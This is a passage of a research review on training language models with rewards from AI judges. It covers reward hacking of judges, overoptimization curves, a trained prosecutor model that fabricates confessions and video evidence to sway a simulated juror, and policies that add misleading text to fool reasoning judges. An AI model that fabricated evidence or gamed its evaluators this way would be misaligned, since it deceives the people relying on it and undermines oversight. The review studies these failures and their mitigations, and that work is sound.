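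Zhou also checked whether the policy had learned to pad its answers. After training, the wrong answers that the judge accepted were shorter on average than before, with a tidy structure and faulty arithmetic. This rules out padding, although other superficial features, such as a confident tone, could still have appealed to the judge. Judges from other model families accepted many of the same wrong answers, so the policy had not merely learned the quirks of one model.

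### A ceiling on the gap

The judge–truth gap can't exceed the share of wrong answers, so accuracy alone sets a ceiling on it. With *a* for accuracy, TPR for the true-positive rate and FPR for the false-positive rate, subtracting *a* from the acceptance rate gives

gap = (1 − *a*) × FPR − *a* × (1 − TPR)

The first term counts wrong answers that the judge accepts, and the second counts correct answers that it rejects. FPR is at most 1 and the second term is never negative, so the gap is at most 1 − *a*.

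Zhou compares this ceiling, calculated from accuracy before training, with the gap after training.

| Setting | Accuracy before training | Ceiling on the gap | Gap after training | Wrong answers accepted after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4-billion model, reasoning suppressed | 20.9% | 79.1 points | 73.5 points | 91% |
| 8-billion model, reasoning suppressed | 32.0% | 68.0 points | 62.0 points | 93% |
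| 4-billion model, chain of thought | 83.6% | 16.4 points | 8.6 points | 54% |
| 4-billion model, TruthfulQA | 89.3% | 10.7 points | −4.1 points | not reported |

Chain of thought means that the model writes out its reasoning before it answers, here on GSM-Plus, a related set of mathematics problems. TruthfulQA is a quiz built around common misconceptions. To get more wrong answers without changing the task, Zhou lowered accuracy in the first two rows by turning off the model's thinking mode and asking for a short structured reply. The instruction lists the final answer before the working, so a model that follows this order gives its answer before it has calculated anything.

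The ceiling explains why the effect could be large when reasoning was suppressed and had to be small with chain of thought. Even then, the judge was still unreliable and accepted 54% of the wrong answers, but the gap was small because there were fewer wrong answers.

The ceiling doesn't fully explain the TruthfulQA result. It left room for a gap of almost 11 points, but the gap was negative because the judge accepted fewer answers than were true. How readily the judge accepts wrong answers at the start also matters. Zhou's risk score multiplies a setting's starting false-positive rate by its share of wrong answers. The score is consistent with the milder result when Meta's Llama-3.1-8B was both policy and judge. That model initially accepted only 13% of its own wrong answers, compared with 65% for the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model.

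The ceiling holds for any judge, because no judge can accept more than 100% of answers, so no experiment could falsify it, although Zhou calls it falsifiable. Experiments can test how close training brings the gap to the ceiling. The gap reached more than 90% of the ceiling with reasoning suppressed and about half of it with chain of thought.

### Replications and limits

Zhou looked for the same pattern in programming, with the policy reasoning normally. A Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion parameters wrote programs for 120 problems, and hidden unit tests (automatic checks of what a program does) supplied the true result. Zhou used best-of-N selection instead of training, with 16 programs per problem and the model itself as judge. Compared with taking a single program, this widened the gap from 20 to 59 points but raised the share that passed the tests only from 27% to 29%.

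In a smaller test, an 8-billion-parameter model from Mistral judged its own answers to 30 problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition. Selecting the answer it rated highest out of 16 gave a gap of 35 points. The data are messy, since 21% of the outputs hit the length limit and 32% had no readable final answer. Among the 300 clean answers, the gap before any selection was 14 points.

Only one replication, by Zhou, repeated the whole training loop. It used GSM8K, with Google's Gemma-3-12B as both policy and judge, and five seeds. In three runs, acceptance rose from about 65% to between 81% and 86%, while accuracy stayed at about 24%. In the other two, neither acceptance nor the false-positive rate rose. The three runs with higher acceptance also produced longer outputs, and the share that hit the length limit rose from 14% to at least 40%. The Qwen3 finding that accepted errors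 became shorter therefore didn't hold for Gemma, and padding may partly explain Gemma's higher acceptance. With so few runs, the 3-in-5 rate is only a rough estimate of how often the problem appears.

The study is a preprint by a single author. Its trained models have at most 14 billion parameters, far fewer than leading commercial systems, and were trained for at most 96 optimisation steps per round. A more serious limitation is that the design weakened both the policy and the judge. The policy had to answer with its reasoning suppressed, and the judge had to give its score before its explanation, all within 256 tokens (word fragments). The 4-billion-parameter model solved 93% of the problems when working on its own. The main result is therefore strong evidence that judge-based training can go wrong in this way, but weak evidence about how often it would if the policy and the judge could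 both reason before answering.

### Self-judged rewards that raised accuracy

Other experiments with similar rewards made models more accurate. In *Self Rewarding Self Improving*, Simonds, Lopez and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen 2.5 7B on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. For example, a player given 2, 3, 5 and 7 can make 19 as (7 × 3) − 2. A frozen copy of the model judged the answers and saw only the final expression, so the model being trained could not sway it with commentary. Checking an expression is also much easier than finding one.

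Simonds and colleagues tried four sets of instructions for the judge. Under three of them, the policy learned to get wrong expressions accepted, and the judge's reward diverged from the true score. The most explicit instructions prevented this, and the policy improved by about 20%, about as much as when a program checked the answers. On integration problems from a university competition, a policy that wrote its own practice questions and was judged by a frozen copy of itself improved by 8 points, to 43%. The competition's qualifying exam has only 20 problems, so a gain of 8 points is fewer than two problems.

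A stronger policy improved when trained against a judge that was worse at the task. Simonds and colleagues used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that scored 42% on the integration exam, to judge a policy that started at 50%. The policy reached 67% and was still improving when they stopped because of the cost.

*Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (Rentschler and Roberts, 2026) provides the closest contrast with Zhou's experiment. It also used GSM8K and a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model that judged itself. The reward was the logarithm of the probability the model assigned to "Yes" when asked whether the answer was correct. Accuracy started at about 30% and passed 90% after a short training run. Across six trials, accuracy followed almost the same curve as it did with training on the answer key.

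*JURY-RL* (Chen, Fu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a reward that combines a majority vote with formal proof-checking, and compares it with an ordinary language-model judge. Training a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 base model on that judge's verdicts raised its accuracy on GSM8K from 64% to 82%, matching the result of training on the answer key. The judge accepted 96% of correct answers, but 24% of the answers it accepted were wrong. Its verdicts were still informative enough to improve the model, although progress during training was uneven.

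Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026), in *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model against a separate judge of about 27 billion parameters. They calibrated the judge on 1,024 labelled answers from other models, so that its stated probabilities roughly matched how often answers were correct. Training against the judge raised accuracy on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, from 72.2% to 76.8%. Training on the answer key raised it to 76.9%, and training on random rewards raised it to 72.8%, a gain within the noise. The random-reward control matters because earlier work had found that Qwen models sometimes improve even on random rewards.

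Throughout that run, the judge's average reward stayed 4 to 6 points below the policy's true accuracy. This evidence is limited because the judge belongs to the authors' company and each reward had only one training run of 100 steps, perhaps too short for exploitation to develop.

### Does the ceiling explain the difference?

Zhou suggests that the audit identifies the conditions in which self-judged rewards go wrong, and the ceiling fits some of these results. Agnihotri and Kapoor's policy was right 72% of the time at the start, which left a ceiling of 28 points. But Rentschler and Roberts's policy started at about 30%, so its ceiling was about 70 points, close to Zhou's 79, yet it learned to solve the problems while Zhou's learned to make its errors convincing. The ceiling limits how large the gap can get but doesn't predict whether training will push the policy towards that limit.

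The results of training on the answer key separate the cases better.

| Study and test | Before training | Trained on the judge | Trained on the answer key |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou, GSM8K, reasoning suppressed | 21% | 20% | about 3 points above the start |
| Rentschler and Roberts, GSM8K | about 30% | over 90% at its peak | over 90% |
| Chen and colleagues, GSM8K | 64% | 82% | 82% |
| Chen and colleagues, MATH-500 | 47% | 63% | 68% |
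| Agnihotri and Kapoor, MATH-500 | 72% | 77% | 77% |

In most of these experiments, training on the judge raised accuracy nearly as much as training on the answer key. Rentschler and Roberts's policy could write out a solution before answering, and its quick improvement suggests that it already had most of the necessary skill, so it could win the judge's approval by answering correctly. Zhou's policy had to answer without writing out a solution, and even training on the answer key helped it little, so it could raise its reward mainly by making its errors more convincing.

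This explanation comes from comparing studies that also differ in other ways. Zhou trained on pairs of accepted and rejected answers, while Rentschler and Roberts used reinforcement learning with a graded reward. None of these studies varied how much the policy could improve while holding everything else fixed.

The judge's strictness also matters. Agnihotri and Kapoor ran a second experiment on 1,758 problems that the untrained policy mostly failed. Only 17% of the policy's answers during training were right, so the judge could have overestimated its accuracy by as much as 83 points. The judge's average probability that an answer was right was 28%, an overestimate of 11 points. It accepted 9% to 10% of wrong answers throughout training. Accuracy on MATH-500 rose by 1.9 points, compared with 3.1 points when the policy was trained with the answer key. A policy with low accuracy therefore does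 not necessarily fool its judge, at least over 50 training steps against a much larger model.

### Accuracy that rises and then falls

Rentschler and Roberts also continued training long after accuracy had levelled off. Accuracy then fell sharply while the reward kept rising. The policy's solutions became formulaic, and many repeated the final answer over and over or declared it "the only logical conclusion". Averaging the verdicts of four different models made the reward smoother but did not prevent the collapse.

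The collapse shows that a ceiling calculated from accuracy before training can be too low. At 90% accuracy, the gap can be at most 10 points, but if accuracy then falls to 40%, the gap can reach 60. Zhou could use the starting accuracy because it hardly changed during those short runs.

Researchers had measured this rise and fall before language-model judges became a common source of reward. Developers often train a reward model to predict which of two answers a person would prefer, then train a policy to score well on it. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) studied how far a policy can be trained this way before its answers get worse. Collecting enough human ratings was too expensive, so they used a large reward model in place of people and treated its scores as the true ones. They then trained smaller reward models on the large model's choices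 and optimised policies against the smaller models.

The true score first rose and then fell, while the small model's score kept climbing. Gao and colleagues measured how far a policy had moved from its starting point with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares two probability distributions. With *d* as the square root of that divergence, they found that the true score *R* followed

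best-of-N selection: *R* = *d*(α − β*d*)

reinforcement learning: *R* = *d*(α − β log *d*)

Here α sets the initial gain and β sets how quickly errors reduce that gain; both differ between the methods. In best-of-N selection, the true score peaks at *d* = α/(2β), and further selection lowers it. Gao and colleagues fitted the formula on up to 1,000 samples per question and then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

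Larger reward models and more training data gave a higher peak. Larger policies gained less from optimization but did not pass their peak sooner, which is mildly reassuring about the small models in the newer studies. Gao and colleagues also show that simple noise can't explain the fall. If the reward were the true score plus independent, normally distributed noise, choosing high rewards would still improve the true score, though by less than expected. A fall requires something more, such as a kind of answer that the reward model systematically misjudges.

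The pattern also appears in DPO, which Zhou used, and related methods. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fits Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning to results from these methods, using GPT-4's preferences to measure quality. Penalising long answers did not remove the problem and may have made it worse.

Rentschler and Roberts's long run follows this pattern closely, but Zhou's results lack the initial rise. By Gao and colleagues' formula, choosing the best of 16 programs moves only about 1.8 units from the starting policy, compared with about 10 for the best of 60,000. Yet even choosing the best of 16 widened the gap by 39 points and barely improved the programs. The judge's preferences were a poor guide to quality from the start, so there was little real improvement that could later be lost.

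How much optimisation a reward model can support depends on the data used to train it. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, find that the best achievable gain grows roughly as the square root of either the KL divergence from the starting policy or the logarithm of the number of human comparisons, whichever is smaller. Once the divergence exceeds that logarithm, moving the policy further brings no more real improvement. By this rule, doubling the gain that 1,000 comparisons can support would take about a trillion comparisons. The result concerns reward models trained on comparisons, so it doesn't set a similar limit for a frozen language-model judge.

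A developer could stop training before accuracy falls. Gao and colleagues found that the usual penalty for moving away from the starting policy had much the same effect as stopping early. Choosing when to stop requires some measure of accuracy, because the reward keeps rising after accuracy peaks. Rentschler and Roberts found that a few known answers can also help during training. Accuracy remained stable when they showed the judge the correct answer for 10% of the questions, and declined only slightly when they did so for 1%.

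## Training to persuade on tasks without an answer key

Showing the judge some correct answers works only on tasks that have them. No answer key gives the right verdict in a disputed trial or the best response to an essay prompt, so researchers who train models on such tasks need another way to find out what the models learned from the reward. Wei and colleagues compare a model's statements with a fixed list of evidence. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) uses a stronger model as a second judge.

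### A prosecutor rewarded for moving a juror

Wei and colleagues train a model to act as the prosecutor in trials from the Old Bailey, London's central criminal court. The cases come from *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games* (Cheng, Shen and colleagues, 2026), which splits transcripts from 1674 to 1913 into separate items of evidence, such as a constable's statement about where he found a bag. Wei and colleagues train on 1,121 cases and hold out 100 for testing.

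The prosecutor is a Qwen3 model with 4 or 8 billion parameters. It sees the full evidence list and makes three arguments of about 500 words each. After each argument, a larger Qwen model playing the juror replies and gives a probability that the defendant is guilty. A neutral juror starts at 0.5, while a stubborn juror, instructed to demand overwhelming proof, starts at 0.1. The reward is the juror's final probability minus its starting probability, plus a small bonus for correct formatting. The training algorithm, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), compares several attempts at the same case and makes the more successful ones more likely. Training lasts 100 steps.

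Unlike the prosecutor in Kamenica and Gentzkow's example, the model can misreport the evidence. It is instructed to be honest about what it presents, but its reward does not depend on honesty. The juror cannot see the list of evidence and is told that any evidence the prosecutor reveals is true. This makes fabrication unusually effective, because a juror that follows its instructions has to believe an invented confession.

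An evaluator that reasons soundly can still be misled by false evidence. Cheng and colleagues gave several large models real evidence a few items at a time and found that the models updated their beliefs moderately closely to how probability theory prescribes. No model was arguing a case in that test, so none of the evidence was false.

Training made the prosecutor much more persuasive. The average rise in the stubborn juror's belief in the defendant's guilt went from 0.49 to 0.86 for the 4-billion-parameter model and from 0.37 to 0.86 for the 8-billion one. This juror starts at 0.1, so after training its belief ended at about 0.96 on average, close to certainty. Over the same 100 steps, the number of fabricated claims rose from about one per game to more than six. By the end, nearly every game against the stubborn juror contained at least one fabrication, compared with 73% of games when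 the model trained against the neutral juror.

One test case shows how the juror's replies can guide the fabrication. The defendants were accused of stealing a sailor's clothes, which a constable had found under a bed in a back room. The trained prosecutor's first argument raised the stubborn juror's belief to 0.45, and the juror said the case still lacked an eyewitness or a confession. In the next round, the prosecutor produced a handwritten confession and surveillance video from a public house. Neither appears in the evidence, and every trial in the collection predates surveillance video.

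After courtroom training, both models also invented substantially more claims in two settings where they had not trained, and the larger model more than doubled its count. In one setting, a seller persuades a buyer to view a house with five possible features, such as a garage. In the other, a nutritionist advises a patient about energy levels. The nutrition test is limited, with 28 scenarios built from the same five facts. A 14-billion-parameter prosecutor also became more persuasive and less honest when Wei and colleagues rewarded belief alone, but they did not test a larger model.

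The prosecutor always argues for guilt, so the model gains nothing by concluding that a defendant is innocent. When the real evidence is weak, it can only argue better or make something up. The experiment is therefore good evidence about training a model to argue for a fixed conclusion, but weak evidence about a model that can choose which answer to defend. It also doesn't measure whether the verdicts became more accurate, because neither the reward nor the results depend on who was actually guilty.

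### Which tactics the reward favours

Wei and colleagues track changes in the prosecutor's methods using a list of 42 persuasion strategies, 11 of which they call misaligned. Some of these distort the facts. Fabrication adds a claim with no basis in the evidence, and misrepresentation twists an item that is there. Others put improper pressure on the juror, such as by misstating the burden of proof. "Belief coercion" means dictating the juror's conclusion, as when the prosecutor announces that the probability of guilt is now over 90%. The average number of different misaligned strategies per game rose by more than 25% during training.

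This count is lenient. The 31 permitted strategies include time pressure, appeals to guilt or fear, and small cues that influence people unconsciously. The count also excludes the prosecutor's omission of evidence that favours the defendant, so a model that had learned to hide all such evidence could still have no violations.

Wei and colleagues then ask which strategies go with large changes in belief. They collected 8,800 games from the two models under different instructions, including some that told the prosecutor to use a single named strategy. A simple correlation would mislead, because a strong case produces a high belief whatever the prosecutor does. They therefore subtract the average effects of the case and of the experimental set-up:

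adjusted belief = final belief − effect of model and instructions − effect of the case

They make the same subtraction for a variable that is 1 when the prosecutor uses a given strategy and 0 otherwise, then correlate the two results. If the juror usually ends at 0.8 in one case and 0.3 in another, a final belief of 0.5 is a poor result in the first case and a good one in the second.

Misrepresentation, belief coercion and fabrication were the misaligned strategies that grew most in training, and they had some of the strongest positive correlations with belief. But logical appeal and anchoring, which Wei and colleagues class as acceptable, also had positive correlations. The reward reinforces both sound arguments and forged confessions, and nothing in it favors the sound arguments.

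Wei and colleagues suggest that training then favours whichever rewarded behaviour is easiest to discover. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (Lyu, Zhao and Qin, 2026) offers some support from tasks with reference answers. For each flaw, it multiplied how often the policy already produced the flaw by how often the judge accepted it, and the policy first exploited the flaw with the highest result. The untrained prosecutor already invented about one claim per game, so the reward could amplify an existing behaviour.

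These correlations do not prove that a strategy persuaded the juror, since a prosecutor may use several at once. The same Qwen model also both plays the juror and labels the strategies, so the correlations will be too high if it detects a strategy more readily in arguments that persuade it.

### Deliberate or unrecognised fabrication

A model that states a falsehood may know that it is false or may have lost track of what the evidence contains. Wei and colleagues call the first deception and the second hallucination. To tell the two apart, they took 100 fabricated claims from each model before training, 100 from halfway through and 100 from the end. They then asked each of these three versions whether the claims about the case were true.

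They ask the question in two ways. In the direct version, the model sees the case and the evidence and has no role to play. In the other, it sees the conversation up to just before the fabrication. The judge then interrupts to ask about the claim and says that the prosecutor must answer truthfully.

Claims from later in training were easier to recognise as false, which is consistent with crude fabrications like the surveillance video. But when tested on the same claims, later versions of the model were worse at recognising them as false. All versions made more mistakes when they answered as the prosecutor. Wei and colleagues conclude that the fabrications come from both deception and hallucination.

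The evidence for hallucination is weaker than it looks. The probe contains only fabricated claims, so a model that had become more likely to answer "true" to any claim would also make more mistakes. The model's answers in role are also hard to interpret, because a prosecutor who sticks to a lie under questioning gives the same answer as one who believes it.

In a further experiment, Wei and colleagues tested more directly whether the model fabricates because it cannot recognise fabrications. If so, teaching it to recognise them should help. They trained the model to distinguish invented claims from real evidence while it learned to persuade. They also included real evidence with one detail changed and real evidence that had been reworded, so that the model could not rely on length or style.

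The prosecutor became almost perfect at spotting fabrications but used nearly as many misaligned strategies per game as before, so poor recognition cannot be the main reason for its behavior. A model that can identify an invented claim and presents it anyway nearly meets the paper's definition of deception, although the prosecutor may not apply this skill while writing an argument.

### What reduced the misconduct

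Wei and colleagues also tried clearer instructions, good examples and a penalty, all with the stubborn juror.

Before any reinforcement learning, telling the prosecutor which strategies it could and could not use reduced the number of misaligned strategies per game by 6% for the 4-billion-parameter model and 14% for the 8-billion-parameter model. Learning from good examples strengthened the effect. To collect these examples, Wei and colleagues had a model argue 200 of the training cases and kept the 614 games in which the auditor, the model that labels strategies, found nothing improper. The reduction was 19% for the smaller model and 27% for the larger when the prosecutor learned from its own clean games, and 45% and 16% when it learned from those of OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini.

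Most of this improvement disappeared once reinforcement learning rewarded belief alone, although the models that had learned from GPT-5.4-mini still broke the rules somewhat less. In one game, the prosecutor listed the forbidden strategies in its private reasoning and said it would avoid them. It then presented a letter, dated two days before the alleged assault, that appears nowhere in the evidence.

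The penalty changes the reward itself:

reward = final belief − starting belief + 0.1 × format score − 0.3 × number of misaligned strategies used

Using one more misaligned strategy now increases the model's reward only if it raises the juror's belief by more than 0.3. The results after 200 steps are below.

| Prosecutor | Fall in misaligned strategies per game | Increase in the belief shift |
|---|---|---|
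| 4 billion, no examples | 56.7% | 27.3% |
| 8 billion, no examples | 55.3% | 26.0% |
| 4 billion, GPT-5.4-mini examples | 72.1% | 31.0% |
| 8 billion, GPT-5.4-mini examples | 60.5% | 48.5% |

Rewarding belief alone had increased the belief shift by about 75% for the smaller model and 130% for the larger, so the more honest models gave up some persuasiveness. Still, the models that combined instructions, GPT-5.4-mini's examples and the penalty traded off honesty and persuasion about as well as GPT-5.4-mini and GPT-5.5. The trade-offs were similar when a DeepSeek model played the juror, so they are less likely to depend on the quirks of one juror.

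Coercive strategies fell more than distortions of fact. This may be partly because the penalty depends on how many kinds of misaligned strategy a model uses in a game, so six fabricated claims bring the same penalty as one.

The penalty also creates a new judge to exploit. The auditor that labels misaligned strategies during training also produces the final counts, so a prosecutor could improve its record with fabrications the auditor misses. Wei and colleagues had doctoral students in computer science review the auditor's labels for 30 games, including some by penalised models after 100 steps. The students agreed with 95% of the labels, and Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.81. This is reassuring, but the students could see the auditor's verdicts while reviewing. None of the 30 games came from the end of the 200-step runs, when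 a prosecutor would have had the most time to learn the auditor's weaknesses.

A prosecutor can exploit a juror without inventing anything. In the case of the stolen clothes, the penalised model invented no confession or video. Its first argument raised the juror's belief to 0.35. Its second mostly repeated the same evidence, yet the belief rose to 0.82. A juror that followed Bayes's rule, as this one was instructed to, would not count the same evidence twice.

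### Sellers, candidates and social media

Writers in advertising and politics normally have a fixed goal, to sell the product or win the vote. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained two 8-billion-parameter models, one Qwen and one Llama, to write sales pitches, campaign statements and social media posts. Each text started from a real product description, candidate biography or news article. GPT-4o-mini played twenty simulated people who chose between two versions, and training made the model more likely to write the version the majority chose. A variant also trained the model to predict what the audience thought of each version.

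GPT-4o then checked the texts for problems such as misrepresentation and disinformation. In 18 of 20 comparisons, models produced harmful content at a higher rate after training than before, even though they had instructions to stay truthful. The changes were much smaller than in the courtroom. Misrepresentation in the Qwen model's sales pitches, for example, rose from 0.9% to at most 1.4%.

The two exceptions both involved the Llama model's social media posts, where disinformation fell from 7.8% to 6.6% under one training method and to 5.5% under the other, while the posts became more popular. Rewarding approval therefore doesn't always make a model less truthful.

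The effect may be weaker because the training pressure was weaker. El and Zou trained their models for a single pass over the preferred texts, and the models' share of contests won rose by at most 7.5 points. The models also couldn't use audience feedback to make a second attempt at a text.

The gain in persuasiveness from practice on simulated customers carried over to real people. El and Zou asked participants which product description would make them more likely to buy, and they chose the trained Llama model's in 520 of 925 comparisons, or 56%. This result doesn't show whether the participants noticed anything false.

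### Judges that reason before scoring

A judge that states its verdict immediately, as Zhou's did, might be easier to fool than one that works through the answer first. Liu and colleagues test this on ordinary chatbot requests, where quality is a matter of opinion. Like Gao and colleagues, they treat one large model's judgments as the truth. Their reference judge, OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b, scores each answer from 0 to 9 for how well it carries out the user's request.

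Liu and colleagues train smaller Qwen3 models, with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, to predict the reference judge's scores. Non-reasoning judges give a score straight away, while reasoning judges write an analysis first. The reasoning judges learn to do this by imitating the reference judge's written reasoning on about 164,000 examples. Reinforcement learning then rewards them for scores close to the reference judge's.

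Three policies with 4 to 8 billion parameters then train for up to 1,200 steps on rewards from the small judges. At intervals, the reference judge scores each policy's answers to 1,000 held-out requests, but these scores do not directly affect the policy's reward.

Policies trained against non-reasoning judges eventually received close to the maximum score of 9 from those judges. Their scores from the reference judge rose at first and then fell. A larger judge raised the peak and delayed the fall but did not prevent it. A penalty for moving away from the starting model did not prevent it either, at any of the four strengths Liu and colleagues tried.

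Reasoning judges with 4 and 8 billion parameters seemed to solve the problem. The policies again earned nearly the highest possible reward, but this time the reference judge's scores rose too. They climbed slowly for 700 to 1,000 steps and then much faster.

Liu and colleagues then read the answers and found that the policies had learned to surround an answer, or a refusal to answer, with text that misled the judge about the task and the quality of the response. The reference judge already had instructions to give very low scores to answers designed to win high scores. Liu and colleagues rewrote these instructions several times to counter this tactic, but it still worked.

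The deception also worked on a judge that was not used in training. Arena-Hard-V2 is a public test in which a judge, here GPT-4.1, compares a model's answers with a baseline model's. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained against the 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge scored 89.6% on creative writing, ahead of Gemini 2.5 and just behind OpenAI's o3. It scored 39.1% on a set of harder technical requests. A version trained against a judge that compared pairs of answers scored 90.8% on creative writing and 86.2% on the technical requests.

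The policies built on Qwen models did worse on this test, so the transfer was strong for only one of the three starting models. GPT-4.1 and gpt-oss-120b both come from OpenAI and may have similar weaknesses. Liu and colleagues did not report results with Gemini 2.5, the test's other standard judge.

### Why the reasoning judges behaved differently

The reasoning judges were not simply more accurate. Liu and colleagues measured how closely each judge's scores matched the reference judge's on a fixed set of answers, using Krippendorff's alpha, shown here on a scale where 100 is perfect agreement.

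| Judge | Agreement | Reference judge's scores for the policies |
|---|---|---|
| 14 billion, non-reasoning | 87.8 | Fell |
| 14 billion, non-reasoning, with written criteria | 89.7 | Fell |
| 4 billion, reasoning, imitated the reference judge | 85.9 | Rose to a high level |
| 8 billion, reasoning, imitated the reference judge | 89.3 | Rose to a high level |
| 8 billion, reasoning, reinforcement learning only | 86.0 | Fell |

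The judge that agreed most with the reference judge was a non-reasoning model that also received criteria the reference judge had written for each request, but policies still exploited it. The 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge that had imitated the reference judge agreed with it less than the plain 14-billion-parameter judge did, yet the scores of policies trained against it kept rising. A test on a fixed set of answers cannot show how a judge will respond to answers that a policy has adapted to it over 1,000 training steps.

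A judge that wrote out its reasoning but had never been trained to imitate the reference judge's reasoning gave much the same result as a non-reasoning judge. The length of the reasoning also mattered. Liu and colleagues trained 8-billion-parameter judges on shorter reasoning, and policies more severely exploited the judge that wrote about 43 tokens than the one that wrote about 200. Neither did as well on average as the judge that wrote nearly 1,000.

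Liu and colleagues take these results as evidence that detailed supervision of a judge's reasoning is valuable. The winning answers suggest a less favourable explanation. By imitating the reference judge's reasoning, the small judge may have acquired its weaknesses as well as its standards. A policy that learned to fool the small judge would then also have fooled the reference judge. Non-reasoning judges had different weaknesses, so the answers that exploited them did not score well with the reference judge. Liu and colleagues did not test this explanation separately.

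### When a judge defines "better"

In Liu and colleagues' design, an answer counts as better if gpt-oss-120b scores it higher. By that standard, the policies trained with reasoning judges succeeded. The standard is useful for studying how two judges disagree, but it can't be used to detect a mistake that both make.

A second judge is therefore more informative when it disagrees with the training judge. If the training judge's scores rise while the reference judge's fall, the policy has probably found something that only the training judge rewards. If both rise, the answers may have improved, or the policy may be exploiting an error that both judges make. Similarly, a peak in one of Gao and colleagues' curves shows where the small and large reward models begin to disagree, but real quality could have started to fall earlier.

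Wei and colleagues have stronger support for their main finding, that fabrication increased. Their list of evidence works as a partial answer key because it settles whether anyone found a written confession, though not whether the defendant was guilty. The automated auditor that checks claims against the list can make mistakes, but a person can check any claim the same way. The finding therefore does not depend on anyone's view of what good persuasion looks like. Findings about coercive language depend much more on the auditor's interpretation.

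Many other tasks without an answer key have parts that someone can check this way. For example, readers may disagree about how good a summary is, but they can check whether its quotations appear in the original document. Such checks can expose invented facts, though they would miss a summary that quotes accurately but leaves out the most important point.

Neither study can show how much real improvement came with the deception, because without known answers there is no accuracy figure to compare with the judge's approval. The prosecutor may have become better at logical argument while it learned to fabricate, and the early rise in the reference judge's scores may have reflected better answers.

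Liu and colleagues found their policy's trick by reading about 100 of its answers, which was enough because the trick was blatant and consistent. A reader would find it much harder to catch an error in an answer that follows the request but goes wrong in a single step that neither judge checks.

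## Debate training with reinforcement learning

Debate training gives an opponent a reason to look for faulty steps that the judge would miss. Researchers first tried it on questions about stories and measured whether the judge's verdicts became more accurate. Later experiments on mathematics measured whether the trained model itself got more answers right.

### Debates about hidden stories

In *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update*, Radhakrishnan (2023) trained versions of Anthropic's Claude 2 model to debate questions from QuALITY, a reading test with long passages. Each question had two candidate answers, and each debater argued for one of them. The debaters could read the passage, but the judge saw only their arguments and chosen quotations, and a program checked the quotations against the passage. Each debater made a single statement without seeing the other's, because earlier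 debaters at Anthropic had failed to engage with their opponents. Each debater's reward was the judge's score for its own answer minus the score for the other answer.

The debaters became more persuasive, and the judge's accuracy on 500 held-out questions rose from 73.1% to 77.7% over 50 training steps. But Radhakrishnan was also training the judge on the correct answers, so this rise is not evidence that the debaters had become more informative. For any given version of the judge, stronger debaters did not clearly make its verdicts more accurate. Radhakrishnan suspected this was because the models of the time were not capable enough.

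A year later, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024), in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, did find this effect. Their debaters were 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 models arguing over the harder QuALITY questions. The judge was GPT-4 Turbo, first fine-tuned on earlier human verdicts. Before fine-tuning, it agreed with a lone persuader 72% of the time, although the persuader was right only half the time. Correcting this made the comparison fairer to single-persuader training.

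Each debater gave two speeches. During training, the model wrote two versions of each speech, and the program played both through to the end of the debate. The model then learned to prefer the version that left the judge more confident in its side, whether or not that side was correct.

The trained debater won 67% of its debates against other versions of itself, up from 31% before this stage of training, and the judge's accuracy rose by 4 percentage points. A model trained without an opponent convinced the judge about 50% of the time, up from 36%, but the judge's accuracy did not change. This model defended the wrong answer in half its cases, so its added persuasiveness helped wrong answers about as much as right ones.

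Training almost doubled the number of quoted words in the debater's speeches. The lone persuader quoted less after training, although the decrease was barely significant, and 98% of the quoted material in its second speech repeated quotes from its first. The debaters' win rates with the training judge had a correlation of 0.98 with their win rates with an untrained GPT-4o judge, compared with only 0.51 for the lone persuaders. Arnesen and colleagues infer that single-persuader training taught the model to exploit the training judge's quirks.

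They also tested how much of debate's advantage comes from having an opponent to answer. The judge was right 68% of the time with a single persuader. Averaging its verdicts on two separate persuaders, one for each answer, raised this to 72%, and letting it read both sets of speeches together raised it to 75%. In debate, where each side could reply to the other, accuracy was 77%. Most of the advantage therefore came from reading both sides. The judge was also as accurate in debates with one speech per side, which had no replies, as in debates with two. Refutation, the mechanism Irving and colleagues rely on, seems to have contributed little.

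The debaters had to defend assigned answers, so this design cannot show whether debate training makes a model better at answering questions. It also gives the debaters more information than the judge, whereas the hardest oversight problems involve a model that reasons better than its judge.

### A generator, a critic and a weaker judge

In their main experiment on mathematics, Kenton and colleagues (2026), at Google DeepMind, let the policy choose its own answer. They used a private collection of problems similar to those in the AIME competition, split evenly between training and validation. The policy was a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model. The frozen judge was Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a smaller model that solved about 67% of the validation problems on its own. The policy started slightly below that level and soon passed it, so the judge increasingly had to assess solutions from a model better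 at mathematics than itself.

The generator reasons privately, then writes a solution that ends in a final answer. The critic sees the question and the written solution, also reasons privately, and writes a critique. The judge reads everything except the private reasoning and casts eight votes. The generator's reward, *r*, is the share of votes in its favour, and the critic's reward is 1 − *r*. The critic loses some reward if its critique exceeds a limit, which was 50, 100 or 150 words depending on the run.

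One model plays both the generator and the critic, so each batch has to train both roles. For each problem, the program picks one of the two turns at random, samples several versions of it, and continues the debate from each version to a verdict. About half of each batch therefore trains each role. Kenton and colleagues also cut the learning rate to a quarter to keep training stable. Both choices make debate training slower than training a single persuader.

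The study compared debate with two other forms of training. In one, the judge read the generator's solution with no critique. In the other, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the answer key replaced the judge. The RLVR results give a rough upper limit on what a judge-based reward could achieve.

| Training | Runs | Peak accuracy on validation problems |
|---|---|---|
| Single persuader | 3 | 72.6% |
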